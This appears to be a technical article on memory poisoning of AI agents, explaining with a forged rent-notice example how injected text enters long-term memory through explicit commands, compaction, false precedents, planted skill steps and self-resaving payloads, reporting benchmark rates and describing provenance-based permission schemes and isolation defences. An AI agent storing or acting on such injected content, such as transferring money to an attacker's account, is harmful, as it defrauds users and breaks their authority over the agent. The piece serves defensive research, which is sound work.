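# Permission Levels for Agent Memory as a Defence Against Injected Instructions

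## How text an agent reads becomes a lasting instruction

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts for a user. On each pass, the model reads the text it has been given and either replies or calls a tool, a function the developer has supplied for a task such as searching the web, opening an email, reading a file or making a payment. The model reads the tool's output as text on the next pass, and the loop continues until the model has an answer. All of this text sits in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The same window holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's requests, the pages and emails the agent has opened, and the agent's earlier replies.

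When the context window fills up partway through a long task, many agents use compaction, in which a model writes a summary that replaces the earlier conversation. The window empties when a session ends, so anything the agent needs to know next time has to come from long-term memory, which is text the agent writes in one session and reads in later ones. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts long-term memory into three kinds. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as a preference or a company policy. Experience memory holds records of past tasks and their outcomes. Procedural memory holds reusable sequences of steps, often called skills, which the agent loads and follows when it gets a matching task. Dash and colleagues regard procedures as the more damaging target because they govern what the agent does, though a false fact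 about where to send money can also have a large effect on the agent's actions.

When an agent's memory is stored as text, the surrounding software copies the saved text back into the context window, and the model reads it along with everything else there. The model itself does not change. An attacker who can influence what the agent saves can therefore influence what it reads in later sessions.

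An agent acts for its principals, the parties whose instructions it may follow. Usually the only principal is the user. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content, such as a web page or an inbox, that the agent reads while doing a legitimate task. Memory poisoning means getting attacker-chosen content stored in long-term memory so that it influences later sessions. Injection is a common way to do this. An ordinary injection works only while the planted text is in the context window, but poisoning needs only one successful write to have a lasting effect. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the company Conscia, as saying that the agent may act on the planted item weeks later, "in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with". The poisoned content can also be a false statement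 rather than an instruction.

The delay makes the attack hard to detect. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that the poisoning is over before the harm begins, so a monitor that examines one exchange at a time never observes both.

### A rent payment

Suppose a household finance agent can read its user's email and make bank transfers. In early March the user, a tenant, asks it to go through the inbox and list the bills. One message is a notice, apparently from the landlord, giving a new payee account for the rent. The agent lists the bills and saves a note with the new account number in its memory. On the first of April the user types "pay the rent". The agent searches its memory, finds the note and transfers the rent to the new account.

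The user asked for a payment and the agent looked up where the rent goes, but only the author of the notice asked for a new payee. The case is difficult because the notice might be genuine. Landlords do change banks, and an agent that refused to remember the notice would be worse at its job. The user may well want to ask in April whether the landlord wrote about a new account. The agent should be able to answer from its note, but not redirect money because of it. A permission level expresses that limit. It is the strongest use the system allows for a stored item, ranging from reporting it to authorising an action.

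*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related case, in which an email misrepresents a user preference so that the agent forwards outgoing invoices to an attacker's address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the preference and apply it to every later invoice.

### Four routes into memory

Dash and colleagues identify four write channels, which differ in what triggers the write and in who or what decides the content.

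| Write channel | What triggers the write | What decides the content | In the rent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Text telling the agent to save something | The command itself | The notice includes a request to save the new account |
| Standing policy | Any content the agent meets during a task | The model's judgement of whether the content fits a rule in the system prompt | The notice only states the account, and the model judges it worth keeping |
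| Compaction | A system event, such as a full window or the end of a session | The summarising prompt together with the model's summary | The summary lists the new account among the month's facts |
| Experience to procedure | The shape of the task: a new workflow, a recovered error, a user's correction, a success | The model's judgement that the steps are worth reusing | The agent turns the month's work into a bill-paying skill with the new account inside it |

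An explicit command to write to memory works as intended when the user gives it, but it becomes a problem when it comes from a page and the agent still carries it out. In a variant that Dash and colleagues call conditional command insertion, the planted text ties the write to an ordinary reply, such as the user's agreement to a follow-up question. The write then seems to follow from the user's own words, so the agent can't safely assume that a user's turn carries only the user's intention.

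A standing policy on what to save leaves an agent more exposed, because the attacker doesn't have to tell it to save anything. The system prompt of the agent OpenClaw, for instance, gave only vague criteria, roughly to save whatever is relevant or important. Dash and colleagues describe two classes of attack that exploit such a rule. Policy-conformant fact injection presents a fabrication as routine knowledge. False precedent insertion supplies a made-up record of a past success in the format the agent uses for its own experience.

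Compaction prompts typically do not ask the model to separate what the user wrote from what a web page contained. Besides losing detail, the summary can therefore give text from a web page the same authority as the user's instructions, which is an authorisation failure. An attacker can repeat a claim in several wordings so that the summariser treats it as important. The attacker can also plant enough text to fill the context window and trigger compaction while the claim is still in it.

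An agent's experience can become a procedure only if the agent writes its own skills. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, saves new skill files without inspecting them and revises each skill during use. It treats any step that ran without an error as validated, so a planted step can become more deeply embedded each time the skill runs, and later steps may come to depend on it.

Dash and colleagues found that all four channels typically have no check between the model's decision to write and the write itself. Searching the store afterwards for the attacker's wording does not make up for this. In the attack model of *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026), a write succeeds if the meaning survives, because a memory writer may summarise, compress or reword whatever it receives. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) describe in *When Agents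 Remember Too Much* how the item then lies dormant until a request close enough to its subject retrieves it, which happens every month for the rent note.

### Why the model does not catch it

Conventional secure software keeps code and data apart by design. A language model instead receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, or word pieces, so the user's command and a stranger's document are both natural language in an agent's context window. Developers add delimiters, role labels and written warnings, which the survey *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

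Dash and colleagues separate two weaknesses. A model may mistake data for an instruction, and it cannot reliably tell which source a piece of content came from once several sources share the context window. The second weakness probably matters more for memory. In April, the agent can act on the rent note even if it doesn't look like a command. The agent needs to know who supplied the account number, and if the note does not record that, the model can only guess from the wording, which the attacker chose.

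Models' internal activations often contain information that distinguishes instructions from data. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), a classifier using these activations could separate the two even when quotation marks and similar cues were misleading. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) trained comparable probes to identify documents containing planted memory instructions. Their best single-layer probes scored between 0.93 and 0.99 across six models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, a model does not necessarily act on this information, and an attacker can search for ways around a statistical signal.

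### How often the attack works

Dash and colleagues built MPBench to measure the problem, and later work has also used it to test defences. The benchmark has 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 benign ones, set in everyday agent work such as email, calendars, files and web browsing. Each attack case has two steps. First, the agent does a task whose material contains a planted directive, and a language model judge checks the memory store for the directive or a paraphrase of it. Then, in a separate session, the agent gets a new request on a related subject, and the judge decides whether its response reflects the directive.

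Dash and colleagues call the first figure the attack success rate, but it measures only how often storage succeeded. The later-influence figure covers only the cases in which storage succeeded, so the "both" columns below give the product of the two rates.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: later influence | OpenClaw: both | HERMES: stored | HERMES: later influence | HERMES: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
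| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| Plausible fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Planted step in a skill | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |
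| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 5.3% | 66.67% | 64.70% | 42.7% |

The rent notice is closest to the plausible fact. On HERMES, 64.50% of plausible-fact attempts entered memory and 42.12% of those changed later behaviour, so about 27% of all such attempts changed later behaviour. On OpenClaw, the same calculation gives one in two hundred. Either rate alone would be misleading. For example, the conditional command entered OpenClaw's memory two times in three but usually didn't change later behaviour.

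Both agents ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with default settings, so the gap comes from the software around it. HERMES has a much more permissive rule about what to save. It compacts memory at only 2,200 characters, which hostile input easily reaches. It also loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, which puts any poisoned entry among the developer's own instructions even when nothing calls for it. OpenClaw reads memory only when the model calls a search tool. Because the agents differ in all these ways at once, the benchmark cannot show how much each difference contributes. Dash and colleagues conclude that saving freely and recalling automatically, which help an agent on long tasks, help the attacker in proportion.

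They acknowledge two limits of their test. It uses one model, and in the email, Slack and web cases the planted content arrived as a labelled block, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted, instead of through a real tool call. The second limit makes the test less realistic, but it also strengthens the result in one respect, since the attacks often succeeded despite the warning.

Results on newer models are more varied. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find text that would make an assistant save a false memory about its user. When models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved false memories meant to steer an agent's later actions in 91.5% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 6.5%. For memories meant to steer conversation, the figures were 99.8% and 64.2%. The researchers then tested the later stages separately, with the false memory already stored. Once Sonnet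 4.6 had recalled the memory for a related task, it affected the agent's actions 60% of the time, compared with 79% to 89% for the other five models. The attack on Sonnet therefore failed mostly because the model didn't save the memory. When all the stages were combined, with a separate model choosing which memories to recall, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model, and in no more than 5% of unrelated ones.

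The memory system matters as well as the model. In the *MemoryDojo* tests, Yang and colleagues appended one planted text to one tool result and let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks, using GPT-5.6-Luna and five open-source memory systems. Four of the systems stored some version of the text in about 98% of runs or more. Mem0 stored it in 61%, possibly because it extracts facts from a session and drops some of the rest. The text influenced later tasks much less often than it was stored. The attacker's aim showed up in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the system, and at least once in 15% to 46% of runs. After an automated search for more effective wording, the share of runs affected rose to between 30% and 71%. The per-run figure matters more for a finance agent, because a single wrong transfer can do the damage.

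A stored instruction can also make the agent save it again. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack with two phases. In the infection phase, the agent reads a hostile page during a harmless task and saves part of it. In the trigger phase, the saved text causes unauthorised tool calls in later, unrelated work. The researchers tested the attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash with two memory designs. The simpler design is a rolling buffer that keeps only the most recent text. It discarded ordinary injections within the 20 or so rounds of the test, but this attack survived every round because it led the agent back to the hostile page each time, and the agent saved the text again. The other design searches a database for relevant entries. The attack stored copies worded to match many different subjects, and about 23 of the top 50 results were malicious even for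 irrelevant requests.

When the agent stored written reflections instead of raw history, the attack's success rate fell from about 77% to about 12%. Prompt-based guardrails helped less, leaving the success rate above 60%. One guardrail put markers around the web page and told the model to obey nothing between them. The prompt placed recalled memory outside those markers, so the warning no longer covered the hostile text once it had moved from the page into memory.

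### Cases outside the benchmarks

Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* shows that an uploaded document could get Google's Gemini to save false facts about the user once the user gave an ordinary reply. It reports that Google rated the risk low in likelihood and impact. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* describes a proof of concept on Amazon Bedrock, run with the platform's guardrails off, in which a web page corrupted a test travel assistant's end-of-session summary. The assistant later sent the user's conversation history to the attacker. Amazon replied that turning the guardrails on gives effective protection. Microsoft (2026) found real-world attempts. In 60 days of email traffic, its researchers identified 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, mostly behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, that tried to make assistants remember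 the company as a trusted source.

The cases Microsoft reported are attempts, and their effect varied between assistants and over time. They came from ordinary businesses that wanted assistants to recommend them. The button opens the assistant with the prompt already filled in, so the company's words arrive in the user's own turn, which complicates any scheme that judges text by its source.

### Why reading the text is not enough

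One defence is to scan incoming content and block whatever looks like an attack. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors. DataFilter caught 23% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 53% of the benign cases. CommandSans caught 52%, with false alarms on 45%. PIGuard caught 38%, with almost no false alarms. PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model as a guard, did best, catching 68% with false alarms on 1%.

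PromptArmor caught 84.44% of what Dash and colleagues call strong-signal attacks, which are explicit commands, conditional commands and repetition aimed at compaction. It caught only 42.50% of weak-signal attacks, which are plausible facts, false precedents and steps planted in a skill. Adapting PromptArmor to memory poisoning barely changed its weak-signal rate, which was then 42.34%. Retraining PIGuard raised its weak-signal rate from 18% to 47% but also caused more false alarms.

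Better detectors will presumably raise these numbers, and they are worth having against planted commands. But a forged rent notice can be identical to a genuine one except for the account number. It then contains no command or odd phrasing to detect, and a larger guard model reading the same words has no additional evidence. Telling the two notices apart requires information from outside the text about who sent each one, by what channel, and whether the user has confirmed it.

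Dash and colleagues therefore argue for defences at the point where memory is written. They want the system to record where each entry came from, keep outside content from counting as the user's word, and judge an entry by what the agent may store and do. The system would then limit what a text can bring about based on its source, rather than on whether it looks hostile, which a careful forger controls. An email can establish that somebody sent a notice about a new account, but it cannot by itself make that account the payee. Under such a rule, the finance agent keeps its note, and when the user types "pay the rent" in April, it reports the notice and asks before sending money to the new account.

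## Choosing permission levels and assigning them by source

The finance agent needs a set of permission levels, and a rule for assigning one to each stored item, so that it can keep the rent notice without obeying it. Most current schemes are based on a rule from 1970s research on military computers, which says that information never becomes more trustworthy than its source, however many programs it passes through.

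### The integrity rule

MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written by K. J. Biba for the US Air Force, addressed a gap in the security models of its day, which controlled who could read classified information but not who could change it. One of Biba's examples was a database of transport routes that many ordinary programs read and a few logistics programs depend on in a national emergency. A secrecy level alone can't protect such a database, because everyone may see it but almost no one should be able to alter it.

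Biba therefore gave each program and each stored object an integrity level, based on the harm that sabotage could cause. Sabotage can be direct, as when one program overwrites another's file, or indirect, as when a trusted program uses data that a malicious one prepared. Biba compared the indirect kind to poison hidden in food. The rent notice works indirectly, because its author can't access the user's bank account but can supply a number to an agent that can.

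Write il(x) for the integrity level of x. Biba's strict policy sets two conditions on access to information:

- A program s may read an object o only if il(s) ≤ il(o).
- A program s may change an object o only if il(o) ≤ il(s).

Suppose information travels from object o₁ through program s₁ into object o₂, and so on until it reaches object oₙ₊₁. At each step, the two conditions give il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ). Chaining the steps gives il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁), so the information can't end up at a higher level than where it started.

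The strict policy doesn't suit agents because an agent trusted to pay bills couldn't open an email from a stranger. Biba's looser low-water-mark policy lets a program read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trusted object it has read. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this policy to agents, so that a model that has read untrusted data may no longer authorise a high-integrity action. The finance agent could go through the inbox in March but couldn't then pay a bill in the same session. The MITRE report describes the policy as having "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice, because a program can lose the access it needs for its own work and can recover only by restarting. Biba's ring policy avoids this by letting a program read anything without lowering its level, but the program must check what it reads. In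 an agent, a language model would have to do that checking, and it can't reliably tell sources apart.

A restart clears the agent's lowered level but not its long-term memory. When a new session starts in April, the agent is back at full trust and retrieves the stranger's account number as its own note. The stored item therefore needs its own level.

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, supplied the rule for an item with several sources. Each object has a class, and a value computed from several objects takes the least upper bound of their classes, which is the lowest class that is at least as high as each of them. Denning was concerned with secrecy, where combining a secret with a public fact produces a secret. For trust, the order runs the other way and the least trusted source sets the limit:

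level(result) ≤ min(level(source₁), …, level(sourceₙ))

If the agent writes a single note from the user's request, the bank balance and the notice, the whole note gets the notice's level. A forged notice and a genuine one get the same level, because the level indicates how far the system will rely on a source, not whether the source is right.

Biba warned that if the levels of stored objects can fall too, careless reading and writing may leave everything at the lowest level. Including one stranger's email in a monthly summary would lower the level of the user's standing orders in that summary, which is a good reason to store small, separate claims. Denning pointed out that information can also flow without being copied. If a program sets b to 0 only when a is 0, then b reveals something about a even when the program leaves b unchanged. Similarly, a stranger's email that contains no account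 number might still lead the agent to choose the wrong one of two accounts it already holds, and a label on copied text would not capture that influence.

### What different schemes rank

*AgentSafe* (Mao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to build levels into agent memory. In its multi-agent system, both agents and information have numbered security levels. An agent may see an item at level i only if its own level is at least i, and it may send messages only to agents at or below its own level. Each agent's memory has a layer for every security level, plus a "junk" layer for messages that fail a validity check.

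The reading rule in AgentSafe mainly protects secrets. It could keep the user's salary from an agent that doesn't need it, but it doesn't determine who may name a payee, since the rent notice is both private and untrusted. The sending rule is closer to Biba's, because it stops a low-ranked agent from writing to a higher-ranked one. However, it ranks the agent that sends a message, not the person who wrote the text in it, so a high-ranked agent that reads the inbox could pass the notice along.

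*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes TMA-NM, a scheme that ranks memory items by origin. A monitor outside the model records one of four origins when the agent writes an item, and the origin fixes what the item may do. Untrusted external content gets "none", the agent's own notes get "inform", and the user and trusted tools get "act". "None" restricts only consequential actions, such as payments, settings changes and sending data out. The agent may still mention an untrusted item in an answer, together with its source, so it can tell the user in April that a notice arrived.

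A note that the agent wrote from the rent notice also gets "none", because it inherits the notice's origin. The "inform" level therefore covers only notes that the agent wrote without untrusted material. Louck's procedure for approving an action checks whether the critical value, such as the payee, derives from any untrusted item. A payee taken from an "inform" note would pass that test, even though "inform" is a lower level than "act". The scheme leaves some doubt about whether such a payment should be allowed, so anyone adopting it has to decide.

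TMA-NM also gives the same level to everything the user types, whether it is a passing remark or an authorisation. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, add a ranking of the claims themselves. They adapt the philosopher John Searle's classification of speech acts and ask who would have to comply with a claim if the agent adopted it. This gives five kinds, from weakest to strongest:

- A description binds nobody. It reports that a source said something.
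- An attribute binds answers about a person or thing, such as which bank the landlord uses.
- A preference binds choices made for a person, such as paying bills early.
- A rule binds every occasion that meets its condition, such as paying the rent on the first of each month.
- A permission changes what the agent may do or whom it may rely on, such as allowing small payments without confirmation.

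SAFE-Mem labels every claim with its kind, authority and scope. Authority is the strongest kind that the claim's source may establish, and scope is the set of people over whom that authority holds. A user's turn has permission authority. A web page, email, document or tool output has only description authority.

| Scheme | Levels, lowest to highest | Who or what assigns them | What they control |
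|---|---|---|---|
| Biba's policies in the MITRE report | Confidential, secret, top secret, by the harm that sabotage could cause | People outside the computer system | Which programs may read, change or call what |
| AgentSafe | Numbered security levels, with a separate junk layer | Preset ranks for agents, with text comparison and a model to judge validity | Which agents may exchange and see information |
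| TMA-NM | None, inform, act | A monitor, from the channel | Whether an item may drive a consequential action |
| SAFE-Mem | Description, attribute, preference, rule, permission | A model assigns the kind, and channel records determine the authority | Which requests a claim may help answer and which tool calls may rely on it |

More levels allow the agent to use a memory in more ways, but each added distinction requires a model to make another judgement. Li and colleagues measured how hard these judgements are by labelling 150 user requests with the kind of claim each one needed, then comparing their labels with those of two models. GPT-5.6-terra agreed with them on whether a description was enough for 94.0% of requests, but on the exact kind of claim for only 84.7%. For the older GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 85.3% and 68.7%. The distinction between reporting a claim and relying on it matters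 most against injected content, and both models made it more reliably than the finer distinctions.

### Working out a claim's effective level

SAFE-Mem combines the first two labels in one formula:

effective level = min(kind, authority)

We can number the kinds from 1 for a description to 5 for a permission, and consider three claims that might end up in the finance agent's memory.

| Claim | Source | Kind | Authority | Effective level |
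|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent should pay the rent on the first of each month | The user's own turn | Rule (4) | Permission (5) | Rule (4) |
| The landlord has a new account number | The emailed notice | Attribute (2) | Description (1) | Description (1) |
| The user has already approved the payment | A web page | Permission (5) | Description (1) | Description (1) |

The user's standing order remains a rule with full force, because the user has the authority to establish something even stronger. It doesn't become a permission, so it can't waive a confirmation step by itself.

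Lowering the account number by only one level prevents the fraud. The agent can still report that an email gave a new account, but it cannot pay into that account, because a payment would require treating the number as a fact about the landlord.

The web page's claim drops four levels, to the same final level. The page's author gains nothing by asserting an approval instead of a fact, because the wording affects only the claim's kind.

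For outside content, the authority label protects the agent, so a mistake about the kind is harmless. The user's own words always have maximum authority, so only their kind limits what they can do. A language model assigns the kind, and if it mistakes a passing remark for a rule, the formula will not correct the error. When the model gets the kind right, the label can prevent ordinary confusion as well as attacks. In an example from Li et al., a user mentions what a colleague likes. The sentence has the user's full authority, but its kind is only a description, so the agent can use it to answer a question about the colleague but won't apply it to the user's own choices.

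### Scope in a shared memory

Suppose the tenant and a flatmate share a finance agent and its memory. Both are principals, so both can establish rules and permissions. But the flatmate must not be able to change where the tenant's rent goes, and no single ranking of levels can express this restriction.

In SAFE-Mem, a principal's sentences have authority only over that principal. The agent may report any claim to anyone, but it may put a claim to stronger use only if the claim's scope includes the person the request concerns. The flatmate's rule about payments therefore applies to the flatmate's payments, but when the tenant types "pay the rent", the agent treats the rule only as a description.

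A conversation participant who is not a principal gets attribute authority over themselves. For example, a landlord in a group chat could establish facts about themselves, but the agent would still treat a new account number from that chat only as a description when making the tenant's payment.

The older models already use this idea. Biba's integrity levels combine a class with a set of compartments, such as logistics or budget control. Denning shows that a ranking and a set of categories together still form a lattice. Some pairs of levels in such a lattice have no order, so the tenant's authority can be neither higher nor lower than the flatmate's.

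Li and colleagues tested scope on EHRAgent, which answers questions about patient records from a memory that several users share. In the MINJA attack, one user plants faulty reasoning in the memory by asking ordinary-looking questions. A victim who then asks about one patient gets another patient's records. The attacker is a legitimate user, so the planted entries carry real authority.

With no defence, 69.0% of the attacks ran. SAFE-Mem without its scope check let 44.4% run, and the full system blocked them all. With the full system, the agent still drafted code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the victim's questions, slightly more than the 66.7% with no defence, so the scope check blocked the code without preventing the model's mistake. The percentages are consistent with a test of about thirty questions, so the rates are rough. Giving each user a separate memory also stopped every attack,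 but it removed 71.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, compared with 2.0% for SAFE-Mem.

Scope of this kind does not protect privacy, because SAFE-Mem leaves reporting open to everyone who shares the memory. A household or office would therefore need a separate rule about who may read what. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, warns that shared memory without an enforced scope can carry both one agent's authority and one user's private facts into contexts where they don't belong. *GateMem* (2026) tests memory systems on usefulness, access control and deletion, using 91 long multi-party episodes and 2,218 checkpoints. It found a consistent tension among the three across a range of memory systems and models.

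### Why origin must come from the channel

Biba noted that the strict policy protects information "only to the extent that integrity levels are properly assigned". The same applies to agent memory, where the attacker writes much of the text. If the system works out the origin from the text, the attacker can fake it with a notice that carries the landlord's name, imitates the user's style or includes a false confirmation from the bank.

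TMA-NM and SAFE-Mem therefore rely on how the text arrived. Louck's monitor sorts text into four groups: the user's prompt, replies from authenticated tools, the agent's own writing, and everything else. Louck suggests authenticating tools with connections in which both ends prove their identity, access tokens valid for only one recipient, or digitally signed replies. The monitor can then raise an alarm when a claimed origin no longer matches the authenticated one.

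Li and colleagues give a short proof of what this achieves for a stored claim that comes entirely from outside documents and that no principal has endorsed.

1. Each sentence in those documents gets description authority from its channel record, which the attacker can't alter.
2. A claim extracted with such a sentence in view gets the lowest authority present, which is again description.
3. The effective level is the minimum of kind and authority, so it can't exceed description.

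Because the argument doesn't depend on the claim's kind or the number of copies, an attacker can't raise the claim's permission level by wording it more strongly or repeating it across many pages. Li and colleagues also rewrote their test attacks to forge an author or a request from the user, and no document raised a claim above description in any run.

In an experiment by Louck, TMA-NM blocked every attempt at a consequential action when it used the recorded origin. Without the recorded origin, 44% of plain attacks, 28% of disguised attacks and 22% of attacks with forged confirmations succeeded, the same rates as with no defence. A language model used as a detector let through 12.9% of the attacks with forged confirmations.

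AgentSafe takes the riskier approach. It uses a model to extract identities from a message and compares the message's wording with a library of criteria. On one of its two datasets, the defence rate against identity manipulation fell from 77.48% after five turns to 45.83% after fifty, which was still better than the 23.13% without AgentSafe. The test used simulated data and did not isolate the identity check, but the decline is a poor sign for a check that depends on the message's content.

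Models also misjudge authority when nobody is attacking them. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, had seven models keep a running memory of who had permitted what in procurement, cybersecurity and finance tasks. When the models updated a structured memory step by step, they recorded false authority for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. Once a false permission was in memory, the models carrying out the tasks acted on it in 99.0% of trials. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) tested seven methods of consolidating memory on seven models and identified source authority as a "missing state variable" in agent memory. Both results favour having ordinary code record an item's origin when the agent writes it to memory.

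### When the channel and the author differ

A channel record shows how text reached the agent, not necessarily who wrote it. Pasted text is the most common example. Li and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to remember that her team buys only EU-hosted services. In the same message she pastes a product review containing a hidden line claiming that her team has approved the product. Her own sentences get permission authority, and every sentence of the review gets description authority.

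This works only if the software records the pasted page as separate from Alice's message. If pasted and typed words arrive as one block of text, the stranger's words get Alice's full authority. The same goes for the pre-filled prompts behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found. It is safer for the interface to mark pasted and pre-filled text as outside content by default.

Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow pasted text. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) allows for this. If a user tells the agent to follow a recipe, the recipe's steps count as authorised within the limits of that request. The authority comes from the user's instruction, so pasting a recipe without comment would not authorise its steps.

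A trusted tool can also return text written by strangers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording who delegated authority to whom separately from where content came from. Both records matter for an inbox, because the user has authorised the agent to read it but anyone can send text to it.

TMA-NM treats a tool's output as trusted only if the tool is on a list of tools that are authoritative about the information they return, and everything the agent passed to it is trusted. Because of the second condition, a reliable translation tool's output is not trusted when the tool is given a hostile page. This condition does not protect against hostile emails, because a request to list March's emails is harmless and the hostile text appears only in the tool's output. The only protection against them is leaving the email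 reader off the list.

A banking tool is harder to classify. The balance comes from the bank, but the reference on an incoming payment is free text written by the sender. If the agent trusted the tool's whole reply, anyone who sent a small payment could write to its memory with the bank's authority. Distrusting the whole reply would discard the balance too. Separate labels for each field would solve the problem, but Louck leaves detailed labelling inside structured replies to future work. Labels would still fail if an attacker took over a trusted tool, since everything it returned would be labelled as coming from a trusted source.

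Documents with several authors raise a similar difficulty. An email thread may quote the user's earlier reply above the landlord's notice. SAFE-Mem gives the whole thread description authority and treats any author names in it as part of the content, so the user's genuine words lose the authority they would otherwise have. This is the safer mistake because a forger can just as easily insert a false quotation. SAFE-Mem can do better in a live conversation because the software records who spoke each turn. A shared document could work the same way if the editing service supplied an authenticated author for every change, but a name typed beside a paragraph would not be enough.

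The agent can create the same problem when it writes its own notes. Suppose the user typed the monthly rent and the notice supplied the new account number. If the agent saves both in one claim, the whole claim drops to a description, and the agent can no longer rely on the amount. It should store two claims, with the amount at the user's level and the account number at the notice's.

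## Keeping raw tool output away from the main agent

Permission levels limit what the finance agent may do with a stored note, but they don't change what it reads. In March it still opens the inbox in the same context window where it plans payments and writes notes, so a command hidden in an email can interfere with both. To address this, several designs give agents permission levels as well as stored items. A main agent talks to the user and makes the plan, while workers with fewer rights read the outside content for it.

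Hostile text has more chances to work the longer it stays in the main agent's context window. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with injections planted in tool results. In tasks that took four tool calls, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 60.53% of the time when the injection arrived in the first round, 15.38% in the second and 5.88% in the third. The agent rereads an early injection at every later step. A late injection also leaves fewer steps to carry out the attack, so rereading may not explain the whole difference.

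### How AgentSys handles a tool call

Wen and colleagues' system, AgentSys, gives each tool call its own worker, a separate run of a language model with its own context window. A call goes through these steps:

1. The main agent picks a tool and declares a schema, which lists the fields it wants back and the type of each, such as text or a number. It does this before any output arrives, so hostile output can't widen the request.
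2. The tool runs, and a worker reads the raw output. The worker also gets the schema and a short trace of the calls so far, but not the user's request or the main agent's conversation.
3. If the worker needs more information, it can call further tools, and each of those calls starts a nested worker. Before a worker's call that could change something, such as sending a message, a validator compares the call with the user's request and the trace. The validator is a language model that never receives raw tool output.
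4. If the validator refuses, a sanitiser (another language model) deletes passages that look like instructions from the tool output, and the worker starts again. After a fixed number of attempts, it returns a preset error.
5. Ordinary code checks that the worker's answer is a valid object in JSON, a standard format for structured data, and passes it to the main agent. The raw output stays behind.

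In March, the main agent might ask the email tool for a list of bills, each with a payee, an amount and a due date. Suppose the landlord's notice also contains a command to transfer money at once. If the worker obeys and requests a transfer, the validator should refuse, because the user asked only for a list. The sanitiser removes the command before the worker returns the bills, so the main agent never reads it. The protection is still incomplete, because the trace shown to the validator includes the arguments of earlier calls. A worker that has read hostile text may have written some of those arguments, so a few of the attacker's words can still reach the validator.

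AgentSys protects the plan from commands, but a notice with no command in it is harder to stop. If the main agent asked for an account number with each bill, the worker correctly returns the forged one, which fits the schema. The main agent saves the number and pays into that account in April. The validator doesn't intervene because it checks only the calls that workers make, not the main agent's own.

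### What the AgentSys tests found

Wen and colleagues ran their main tests on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. On AgentDojo, AgentSys cut the attack success rate from 30.66% to 0.78%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate with AgentSys was 4.25%. Task completion on AgentDojo barely changed without attacks, from 63.54% to 64.36%, and rose under attack from 48.27% to 52.87%.

The average hides large differences between kinds of task. Completion of travel tasks rose from 55% to 70%, but completion of office tasks, which include email, fell from 82.5% to 67.5%. Results also varied between models:

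| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, AgentSys | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AgentSys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.54% | 64.36% | 30.66% | 0.78% |
| GPT-4o | 70.86% | 76.68% | 51.68% | 2.54% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.75% | 74.87% | 3.79% | 0.28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.31% | 84.12% | 7.84% | 1.15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.49% | 72.68% | 36.90% | 4.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.15% | 26.40% | 14.11% | 3.45% |

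Wen and colleagues suggest that a shorter context helps the main agent stay on task, but in runs without attacks, only the two GPT-4o models completed more tasks with the defence. GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, already resisted most of these attacks on its own, and AgentSys lowered its completion rate in attack-free runs by about ten percentage points.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, again with GPT-4o-mini:

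| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.54% | 30.66% |
| Validator and sanitiser, no isolation | 62.49% | 8.62% |
| Isolation only | 56.10% | 2.19% |
| Isolation and validator, no sanitiser | 57.66% | 1.54% |
| Isolation, with every output sanitised and no validator | 50.85% | 0.18% |
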